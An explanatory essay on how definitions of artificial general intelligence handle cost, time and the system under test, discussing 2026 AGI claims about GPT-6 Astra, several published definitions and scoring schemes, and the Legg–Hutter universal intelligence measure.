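# Does bought reasoning time count as general intelligence? Definitions of AGI and the role of cost and time

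## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do the whole range of mental work people do, rather than one kind, such as playing chess or translating. Several companies have made building one their stated goal. Most definitions of AGI compare the machine with human beings, and most set no limit on the time or money it may use to match them. That omission mattered little while no machine came close, but a customer can now pay a single AI model to reason about one hard problem for hours or days, and such long runs have solved famous open problems in mathematics. Whether these successes are a sign of general intelligence or only of heavy spending depends on which definition of AGI is used and how it treats cost and time.

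### The claims of September 2026

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman personally believed that the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reports his view that AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in the one big moment he once predicted. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes the exchange and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

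Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X without hedging that "AGI has arrived". Huang was not a neutral judge. OpenAI used Nvidia's chips to train Astra, and The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, records Huang making the same claim in March, more than five months before Astra's release.

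Neither man named a test. The nearest thing to a definition was OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, quotes it alongside Brockman's "I think we're there", and The Next Web takes it to be the standard he used. The phrase comes with no procedure for showing that Astra falls short of it. Brockman's colleagues gave different answers. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese essay on why people still won't call such a strong model AGI, reports that about a week earlier OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company was not quite there, while its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said it was 80% of the way. The essay treats the wider disagreement as a sign that AGI has not arrived. That doesn't follow, because people with different definitions can agree on everything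 Astra does and still disagree about whether to call it AGI.

On 10 September, the AGI Society, the nonprofit that organises the field's annual research conference, published a more careful attempt. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares Astra's published results with the tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. The list starts with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation. It also includes making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, Atari games, the crash rates of driverless cars, and ten tasks from Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would treat success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality.

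Astra's record against this list is patchy. It scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, a benchmark of professional work. Nobody had run some of the proposed tests on Astra, and for Turing's game the Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. The Society concludes that "There is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI." A survey at the field's 2020 conference had already gathered at least seven rival proposals. A robot that makes coffee and a program that holds a conversation have passed different tests, and neither result gives a judge a way to compare them.

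In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, suggests that the "general" in AGI probably rules out any single test. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, does not believe that Astra has achieved AGI, because she thinks no definition is stable enough to support that judgement. The lack of a stable definition is a good reason to withhold judgement, but not to conclude that Astra isn't AGI.

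### Where the term came from

The term "artificial general intelligence" has been loosely defined from the start. Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used it in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races, but few people noticed. Gubrud feared that if advanced AI fully automated military production, a confrontation between equal powers would become unstable, because each side would feel pressure to arm or strike first.

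Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their provisional title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew would be too controversial. According to his account in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, he emailed friends to ask for a better title, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love the name but preferred it to the alternatives. He heard about Gubrud's paper only some years later.

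In *Artificial general intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) distinguish their field from ordinary AI research by its explicit focus on "engineering general intelligence in the short term". Much of the other AI research at the time was what people now call narrow AI, meaning systems that do one task. Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, could only play chess. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the term "artificial general intelligence" as an attempt to return to AI's original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers it as a pejorative. She thinks it arbitrarily divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time, although some of the "narrow" work, including game playing, later helped machine intelligence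 advance.

The contrast did not fix a level of ability. Goertzel concedes that no real intelligence will be totally general, which makes generality a matter of degree, and he regards the human level as an arbitrary point on the scale. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google separates generality from ability in an interview with Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. He says a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general. Breadth is the range of kinds of task a system can do, and depth is the difficulty of the hardest task it can do within one kind. By breadth alone, AGI arrived years ago, as Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023. Many people who now use the term also want great depth. A run of several days on one mathematical problem is evidence of depth, and much of the dispute over such runs is about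 whether they are evidence of breadth at all.

### How a model works and how a customer buys more reasoning

A model such as Astra is a neural network, which uses a very large collection of numbers called weights to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed while people use the model, a stage engineers call inference. A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are chunks of text about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. At each step it computes how likely each possible next token is given the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Every new token takes another pass through the network, so a longer output costs more to produce.

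A reasoning model has been trained further to write out its working before it answers. It tries an approach, checks it, drops it and tries another. The working consists of ordinary tokens, so the model can generate a few hundred or many millions of them for a question without any change to its weights.

A run that lasts days produces more text than fits in the context window, the largest amount of text a model can take into account at one time. The harness, the software around the model that feeds it input, keeps its notes and runs its tools, has to handle the overflow. Earlier systems summarised the work so far when a window filled up, and each summary could lose the detail of why a fix had failed. According to OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra can keep notes from one window to the next and search earlier windows in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. An agent is a model that a harness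 runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as opening a file or clicking a button, and the harness carries it out and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next action.

OpenAI charges $10 for every million tokens Astra reads and $50 for every million it writes, so a run that writes 20 million tokens costs $1,000 before the charge for reading. The simplest way to buy more reasoning is to raise the effort setting, which controls how much reasoning the model does before it answers. Subscribers can buy credits beyond their allowance or choose a plan that includes Astra Pro, a premium version of the model. Customers can also run many copies of the model on the same problem at once and keep the best answer, if they have a way to recognise it.

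Repeated attempts can raise a model's score without any change to its weights. On SRE-Bench, where a model must work out a program's logic without seeing its source code, OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. The weights still matter, since OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved only 68.7% within four attempts, far fewer than Astra solved in one.

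### Four blanks in any definition

An operational definition defines a term by specifying a procedure and which result counts. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman admires Turing for sidestepping the question of what intelligence is. Turing instead offered an "operational definition", under which a machine is intelligent if a person talking to it cannot tell it from another human. Brockman then calls AGI "blurry" and offers no test of his own.

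A precise procedure can still be a poor one. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of someone who defines happiness as the number of times a person smiles per day, and so understands happiness less well. Critics have made a similar complaint about Turing's test. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a version of it with five-minute text conversations. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, but the result did not end the argument about AGI.

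Any operational definition of AGI that compares a machine with people must specify the tasks, the humans used for comparison, the budget, and what counts as the system. Johnson gave a similar list when she examined the phrase "generally smarter than humans" for Information Age. She asked "Which humans? Smarter at what?" and then raised conditions, tools and memory, but she did not mention cost.

Early ideas about which tasks a machine must do included physical ones. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. Machines kept struggling with physical objects, and Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions then shrank to mental tasks, and later to whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work". Johnson objects that wages, regulation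 and institutions determine what has economic value, so ethical judgement or care may not count. The share of tasks a machine must do matters as much as the choice of tasks. Walsh expects that Astra fails at some trivial things an eight-year-old can do. If he is right, Astra does not match all human abilities, though it could still match most of them.

The reference human, the person a machine is compared with, could be a typical adult, an expert, or the best performer alive. A machine may beat one of these and lose to another. Goertzel, who has been using Astra, told Musser that it does only what he could do on his own, but faster. Most people could not say the same. His remark also assumes that the human has plenty of time. A skilled person can do things in a month that they cannot do in an afternoon, so a fair comparison needs a time limit for both the human and the machine.

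A machine's budget is the limit on money, tokens or time for one attempt at a task. These units do not convert neatly into one another. For example, OpenAI sells a fast mode that runs Astra at up to twice the speed for twice the price, with no extra reasoning. A limit on hours alone would therefore favour whoever could pay for speed. Published scores often do not specify the budget. Those on OpenAI's launch page are "the maximum at any effort", and the page seldom reports how much money, time or tokens Astra used to reach them. One exception is OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary software, where Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes.

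Some researchers would count efficiency as part of intelligence. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need the entire internet to learn, or vast computing power to answer the simplest query. The AGI Society's list already includes a test that allows for time, the Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, which José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe designed to accommodate agents that work at different speeds.

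The system under test might be the weights alone, the weights with a harness, a hundred copies with a program that picks the best result, or everything a company has built. Which one is tested can decide the result. Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. The choice also determines which system gets credit. The AGI Society warns against counting OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof as Astra's, because a more capable internal model produced it. A Stratechery interviewer asked Brockman whether AGI requires continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience that carries over to later tasks. Brockman replied that it is a detail whether memory sits in the weights or in a scratchpad of notes, as long as the system can learn and adapt. On that view the notes are part of the system, whereas a test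 of the weights alone would find that Astra had learned nothing from a week's work.

The budget is also hard to separate from the system. If a customer pays for a hundred copies of a model to work on one problem, the purchase can be counted either as one system with a hundred times the usual budget or as a much larger system whose parts each have the usual budget. A spending limit per copy limits total spending only if the number of copies is also limited.

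## Definitions that ask for human breadth

The most detailed attempts to fill these gaps measure a machine against the range of mental work that people do. Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, contributed to three of the four discussed here. One of them, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), is a Google DeepMind paper that replaces the yes-or-no question with a series of levels. Morris and colleagues think the level they call Competent AGI best fits most earlier definitions. A machine reaches it by performing at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks.

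Legg gave a simpler definition of his own in a podcast interview, Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025). He calls a machine minimal AGI if it can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), another paper Legg co-wrote, compares a system with a sample of people across ten mental faculties.

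The remaining definition comes from outside DeepMind. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) has 33 authors, including Gary Marcus and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. It requires an AGI to at least equal a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency".

| Definition | Tasks | Humans for comparison | Time and money allowed | What counts as the system |
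|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Most non-physical tasks, exact share left open | Adults who have the skill in question | No limit | Not specified |
| Google DeepMind podcast: Legg's minimal AGI | Anything mental that people can typically do | People in general | No limit | An "artificial agent" |
| Burnell and colleagues | Tests of ten mental faculties | Adults with at least an upper secondary education | Speed measured separately, no limit on cost | The whole system with its built-in tools |
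| Hendrycks and colleagues | Tests in ten mental domains | A well-educated adult | Speed tests for simple tasks, no limit on cost | The AI's own abilities, with suspicion of substitutes for them |

### From a definition to a score

Morris and colleagues rate depth and breadth separately, calling them performance and generality. Emerging, the lowest level of performance, means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. Competent, Expert and Virtuoso are the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and Superhuman means better than everyone. At each level, a system is either narrow or general. They rate Deep Blue as Virtuoso but narrow. They rate ChatGPT, as of September 2023, as Emerging AGI because it wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but did most other things worse.

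Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade generality itself. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that the earlier scheme makes generality a binary property, and they propose five levels based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. The objection has some force. Suppose two systems are passable at everything, but one reaches the Competent level on 5% of tasks and the other on 45%. Under the earlier scheme, both are Emerging AGI, although the second is much closer to the next level.

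Morris and colleagues do not fix the share of tasks that a general system must pass. They expect it to be "a very high percentage", but probably not 100%, because people perform unevenly too. They also leave the list of tasks open and propose no benchmark. Their scheme is useful for saying what kind of AGI someone is claiming, but nobody can use it to calculate a rating for Astra.

Under Legg's own test, a single failure disqualifies a system as AGI. He describes the test's two phases in the Google DeepMind interview. The first is a suite of perhaps thousands of tasks on which he knows how people typically perform. If the system passes them all, a team gets "a month or two or whatever" to find something mental that people can typically do and the system can't. The team may look inside the system and try anything it likes. If the team finds nothing, Legg would say that for most practical purposes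 AGI has arrived.

The search addresses a weakness of fixed task lists, which is that engineers can build a system just for the list. Legg raises this objection to a proposed test in which an AI must turn a sum of money into a much larger one, because a trading program might pass it and be able to do nothing else. The search also means that nobody has to agree on the right tasks in advance, although the testers still have to agree on what people can typically do.

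In that interview, in December 2025, Legg said that AI systems were still poor at learning new skills over an extended period, among other weaknesses. He said they could recognise cars in a picture but had trouble working out that the car that looked smaller was actually bigger but further away. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that Legg told the Financial Times in September 2026, after Astra's release, that it was premature to declare AGI.

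Hendrycks and colleagues do produce a number, a score out of 100. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from over a century of test results by grouping tests on which the same people tend to do well. They give each of ten domains 10 points and divide those points among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, induction is worth 4 points, deduction and theory of mind (working out what other people know or believe) 2 each, and planning and adaptation 1 each. An evaluator gives the model tasks for each ability, decides how many points the model has earned, and adds them up.

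GPT-5 scored 7 points for on-the-spot reasoning. It lost half of the induction points and the point for adaptation, which requires inferring an unstated sorting rule from feedback on its guesses. Its total was 57%, compared with 27% for GPT-4, on a scale where 100% would count as AGI.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
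| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The largest deficit is in storing new long-term memories, where neither model earned a point. The tasks are ordinary, such as recalling an address the user mentioned earlier in the day or the ending of a draft the user shared yesterday. GPT-5 did better at retrieving what it had learned in training, but it earned none of the 4 points for avoiding made-up facts.

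These scores are from 2025 and don't show how Astra would do. In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Anyone can apply the scheme to a newer model because people can grade its tasks by hand, but two graders may arrive at different totals.

### What a long run could earn

A week of reasoning about one famous problem would add little under any of these schemes, except the most demanding version of Legg's. Hendrycks and colleagues award ten points for mathematics, covering arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus, and GPT-5 already has all ten. A model that proved a century-old conjecture would get the same score. Burnell and colleagues compare a system's score in each faculty with the distribution of human scores. If a system already outscores 99% of the sample at problem solving, a historic proof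 can raise it by one percentile at most. Legg's minimal AGI doesn't require such a proof, since people can't typically produce one.

Legg also describes a higher level, full AGI, which covers the whole range of human thought, including new theories in physics and great symphonies. Famous proofs are evidence for only one part of it. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind founder, sets a similar bar for AGI itself. In an interview that CMSWire published, he says AGI requires the highest levels of human creativity, and that solving a conjecture is not enough. A machine should also come up with "a breakthrough conjecture".

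Longer reasoning would matter more if it let a model pass many different tasks that it would otherwise fail, because whether the model counts as AGI could then depend on its budget. Morris and colleagues set no budget limit, and two of their principles count against setting one. They judge what a system can do rather than how it does it, and they accept a demonstration as sufficient even if nobody uses the system. On a plain reading of these principles, a machine that needs a week and $100,000 to do what an office worker does in an afternoon has still shown that it can do the work.

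The earliest definition, in Gubrud's 1997 paper, was stricter about time, describing AGI as systems that rival or surpass the human brain "in complexity and speed". Morris and colleagues quote this and object to the comparison with the brain's complexity because it concerns the processes inside a system. Their own definition also has no speed requirement, but their objection doesn't apply to speed, since a user can time an answer without knowing how the machine produced it.

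"Levels of AGI" recognises that a system may perform worse in practice than in principle. It rates DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator, as Expert in theory but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most people couldn't write the prompts that produced its best images. A system whose best results cost more than most customers can pay would be a similar case, but the paper doesn't discuss price.

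Of the four definitions, only the one by Hendrycks and colleagues makes speed a condition of AGI. Its speed domain consists of ten one-point tests, such as reading a passage, copying text for 60 seconds, reacting to a colour and drawing circles with a mouse. GPT-4 and GPT-5 earned only the points for reading, writing and arithmetic. Hendrycks and colleagues note that GPT-5 "often requires a long time to answer" in its thinking mode. But the domain covers only simple tasks. A model that took a month over every hard problem would lose no points in this domain if it did the simple tasks quickly. A model that failed every speed test could still score 90% overall, short of the 100% that counts as AGI.

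"A Definition of AGI" puts cost in a separate category, "Replacement AI", which it defines as an AI that performs almost all tasks "more effectively and affordably" than people. Its definition of AGI therefore leaves cost out deliberately, and a system that met it would count as AGI even if it were too expensive to use.

Burnell and colleagues briefly discuss response time, noting that a driverless car must notice a hazard quickly and that a system that fixes a software bug in a minute is more useful than one that takes six hours. They leave speed out of their ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they recommend measuring it alongside all of them. They want people and machines to take the tests under the same conditions, and list instructions, answer format and access to tools, but they set no time limit. An evaluator could meet all of these conditions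 while giving a person one hour and a machine a thousand hours.

Legg's test gives the testers a deadline, but he doesn't say how long the system may take on each task, which could affect the result. If a system needed a week for every answer, a team that set it one task at a time would see about eight answers in two months, and finding no weakness in so few would mean very little.

### Substitutes for a missing ability

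Whether a long run shows breadth also depends on what is allowed to substitute for an ability the model lacks. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about "capability contortions", in which engineers use a model's strengths to compensate for its weaknesses. Their main example is using a long context window in place of long-term memory. A programmer can put all the code of a large program into the window, and the model can then answer questions as if it had learned the program. But the model has stored nothing in long-term memory, so the programmer has to supply the code again the next time.

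The authors object to long contexts partly because of their inefficiency and computing cost. They add that so much text can overload the model's attention, and they expect the method to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. They suggest that a real memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights to take in new experience. They object similarly to searching outside sources, which makes up for a model's unreliable recall of facts but doesn't give it a growing memory of its interactions with people. People who mistake these workarounds for breadth may misjudge when AGI will arrive.

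Burnell and colleagues accept substitutes much more readily. They are neutral about how a system stores information and would test only how well it keeps track of that information over time. They would also test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose the parts and may not be able to separate them. They admit that this awkwardly makes a model's measured intelligence depend on its harness, much as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They also note that tools can invalidate a test, since a test of historical knowledge no longer measures what a system remembers if the system can search the internet. At a minimum, they would give the human participants the same tools.

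The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the memory tasks that Hendrycks and colleagues describe also test behaviour. If a harness saves an address in the morning and retrieves it in the afternoon, the system has recalled the address, whatever its weights contain. The remaining disagreement is over their prediction that such methods will fail as the work gets longer, which experiments can check. Astra's harness can keep notes and search earlier context windows, so Astra would have to be tested on storage rather than assumed to score zero like GPT-5.

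### Ten scores and one verdict

Even when every domain score is settled, the verdict depends on how the evaluator combines them. Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean, the sum of the ten scores divided by ten. A geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the scores, so a zero in any domain makes the whole result zero. A system that scores 57 in all ten domains and a system that scores about 81 in seven and 0 in three both have an arithmetic mean of 57, but the first has a geometric mean of 57 and the second has a geometric mean of 0.

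Hendrycks and colleagues see the problem. They say that a system with a total of 90% but nothing for memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores and not just the total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, goes further and changes the rule. Fourati's argument is that general intelligence needs adequate ability in every essential domain, so that brilliance in one shouldn't make up for failure in another. The measure uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, *p*:

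*M*(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) / 10)^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the domain scores, written as fractions. *M*(*p*) is the arithmetic mean when *p* is 1 and approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0. At −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down more. For very large negative values of *p*, only the lowest score matters. Fourati averages *M*(*p*) over values of *p* between −1 and 1, which is the area under the curve divided by the width of the interval. A system with the same score in every domain keeps its original score, while GPT-5 falls to 24% and GPT-4 to 7%.

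Fourati starts from an arithmetic mean of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the total in the table, but this makes little difference. The treatment of zeros matters more. Fourati replaces a score of zero with one in a million to keep the formulas from breaking down. GPT-5's geometric mean should be 0, but this floor raises it to 16%, and a floor of one in a thousand would roughly double that. The averaged measure depends much less on the floor and would still be about 22% without one.

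Fourati's measure remains very sensitive to the weakest domain. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that differs only in scoring 30% for memory storage. Its arithmetic mean is 3 points higher than GPT-5's, but its score on Fourati's measure is more than double, at about 55%. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about a hypothetical amnesiac with full marks in nine domains and none in memory storage. Its arithmetic mean would be 90%, but it would score about 38% on Fourati's measure.

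This makes the score depend heavily on how researchers draw the boundaries between domains. If storage and retrieval formed a single memory domain, GPT-5 would score 4 points out of 20 in it, or 20%, and would have no zero in any domain. The geometric mean across the nine domains would then rise from zero to about 54%, although the model would be the same. The arithmetic mean would rise only from 57% to 61%. A strict rule therefore requires a good argument for the list of domains as well as for the rule.

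Fourati draws support from psychology, where severe imbalance between abilities tends to go with impairment, and from engineering, where the weakest part can limit a whole machine. The engineering argument transfers more easily to AI, because a machine's abilities may not depend on one another as a person's do. Fourati also points out that two versions of GPT-5 scored roughly 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, which is closer to an average of 24% than to one of 58%. This is weak evidence, because the share of puzzles a model solves and its average across ten abilities are different quantities, and there is no reason to expect their percentages to match.

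Burnell and colleagues report a profile with one percentile for each faculty, so they do not have to choose a kind of average. But they also say that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty "cannot match the generality of human intelligence". In effect, one low score is enough to disqualify a system, as one failure is in Legg's test. Morris and colleagues instead ask for a given level on most tasks, so a system can fail some tasks and still qualify.

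### Which people?

Some definitions of AGI set requirements that almost no person meets. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects sample definitions, including one that requires an AI to perform all human cognitive skills "better than the smartest humans". Hassabis's requirement is slightly lower, but no person has met it either, since nobody has both composed like Mozart and done physics like Einstein. An individual person is the standard example of a general intelligence, so if almost everyone fails a definition, it is hard to see why failing it should count against a machine.

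Defenders of a high bar can reply that they want to mark the point at which AI changes the world, and that exceptional people make most scientific discoveries. A machine that could do only what a typical person can do might not discover anything. This is a good reason to care about the higher level, but not to call it the threshold of general intelligence. In the Google DeepMind interview, Legg says he keeps the minimal bar low because a higher one would demand things that many people can't do. He adds that a machine could meet the low bar without revolutionising anything, since the typical person isn't going to find a successor to quantum theory.

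Legg and Hassabis now help to run the DeepMind Institute. According to Constantin, its launch essay counts a machine as AGI only if it has every mental ability of the human brain. So a machine could meet Legg's minimal definition without meeting the essay's.

Definitions that sound modest can also exclude most people. Morris and colleagues compare a machine only with adults who have the skill in question, so its English is compared with that of fluent speakers. The comparison group therefore changes from task to task. A Competent AGI might have to match the median programmer at programming, the median accountant at accounting and the median translator at translation. Each of those is an ordinary level of skill, but no one person has them all. How far the standard exceeds one person's abilities depends on the list of tasks, which the paper leaves open. If the list contained only things that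 nearly everyone learns to do, the standard would be close to what a single person can do.

Hendrycks and colleagues try to prevent this by specifying the abilities that well-educated individuals frequently have, not the combined knowledge of all of them. But their sample questions include the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture, and plenty of graduates would miss at least one. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a score of 100% describes a "highly proficient" individual who has mastered every domain, not simply someone with a college degree. A typical well-educated adult would presumably score lower, and so would not qualify as generally intelligent under a definition based on what such adults can do.

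Burnell and colleagues criticise existing measures, including the one just described, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. They propose testing a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, then locating the machine in the spread of their results. They describe a system that beats the median in all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but far fewer than half of the people would beat the median in all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, about one person in 1,024 would. People who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so the real share is higher, but most of the sample would still fall below the median in at least one faculty. Burnell and colleagues describe such a profile as having significant cognitive weaknesses, a description that would therefore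 fit most people.

Legg's no-failures rule has the same effect, even though he chose his bar to avoid it. If 99 people in 100 can do each of a thousand tasks, and failures are independent, only about one person in 23,000 would pass them all. Again, the true share would be higher, because the same people tend to fail several tasks. Elsewhere in the interview, Legg gives a softer version: minimal AGI should no longer fail in ways that would be surprising in a person. An occasional arithmetic slip would not be surprising, so a machine could make one and still pass. This version fits his purpose better, but it relies more on the testers' judgement.

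A sample like the one Burnell and colleagues propose would allow a fairer rule. Evaluators could measure what share of the people in it pass the same combined test as the machine, including the requirement to pass in every faculty. If only 2% did, a machine that failed would have the same result as 98% of the people.

That share would depend on how long the people had, both to prepare and to answer. Most adults can't play a decent game of chess, but many could after a month of lessons. Morris and colleagues deal with this by comparing the machine only with people who have the skill. Evaluators could instead train the participants and compare the machine with the median of the trained group. The length of the training would then be part of the definition.

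## Why a definition needs a limit on time and computation

Shane Legg, who described minimal AGI in the Google DeepMind interview, had defined intelligence with an equation eighteen years earlier. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) presents a measure meant to work for a person, a dog, a chess program or a machine nobody has built yet, so it does not use people as the standard. The equation puts no limit on how much computation an agent may use. Because the equation is exact, the consequences of leaving out a limit are easier to see than in definitions written in ordinary language.

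### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In the mathematical version, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one of their examples the environment tosses two coins each round, and the agent earns a reward if it guesses the number of heads. The agent's overall score is

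Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that determines the next observation and reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments in which the total never exceeds 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
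- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with an 11-bit program has half that.
- Σ means adding up the results for every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate.
- Υ (upsilon) is the total, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence.

Deep Blue collects a lot of reward in chess and hardly any elsewhere, so it scores lower than a very simple program that keeps statistics on which actions have paid off. The weights given to environments follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification for the measure. But the dispute is over which environments should count most, and no choice of weights would make the measure account for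 the agent's own computation.

The formula has no term for that computation. The agent affects the score only through its actions, and the environment waits for each one, so an agent that computes for a billion years before every move loses no points. As *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out, two agents that act identically get the same score even if one needs infinitely more computation. The highest possible score goes to AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which weighs every possible environment and future before each action. No computer can run AIXI, and no one can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge that this makes it hard to build a practical test.

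The equation rewards learning from few attempts. Legg and Hutter remark that trying a vast number of solutions might eventually work without much intelligence, and an environment can give less reward for later success. An agent that submits a million wrong answers before the right one may therefore get very little reward. But an agent that checks the same million answers internally and submits only the right one gets the full reward, because the equation doesn't penalise work done before acting.

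### Trying every proof

Mathematics is well suited to internal checking because a short program can verify a formal proof, in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by fixed rules. Another short program can find proofs by generating every string of bits in order of length and passing each one to the checker until one proves the desired statement. This program will eventually find a proof if one exists, and otherwise it will run forever. It contains no mathematics beyond the axioms and rules, and proving one theorem doesn't make it any faster at proving the next.

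The logician Kurt Gödel discussed such a search in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann. Aaronson (2011) explains the letter's importance in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. In the 1930s, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing had shown that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every statement, whether it has a proof. Gödel saw that the problem becomes solvable if one asks only about proofs up to a given length, since a computer could try them all. The important question is then how long the search takes.

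A proof of 1,000 bits is only about 125 characters long, but there are 2^1000 strings of that length, or about 10^301. A computer that checked a billion billion strings a second would need about 3 × 10^275 years to check them all. The physicist Seth Lloyd has estimated that the universe can have performed at most 10^120 elementary operations in its history. Even if each operation checked one string, that would cover proofs of up to about 400 bits, or 50 characters. Because every extra bit doubles the number of strings to check, buying a million times as much computation extends the search by only 20 bits, or less than three characters.

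These numbers apply to one bad method, and a much better one may exist. Gödel noted that if a machine's running time grew only in proportion to the proof's length, or to its square, the machine could replace mathematicians' reasoning on yes-or-no questions. Whether such a general method exists is essentially the P versus NP problem, which is still open. Nearly all complexity theorists assume that no such method exists.

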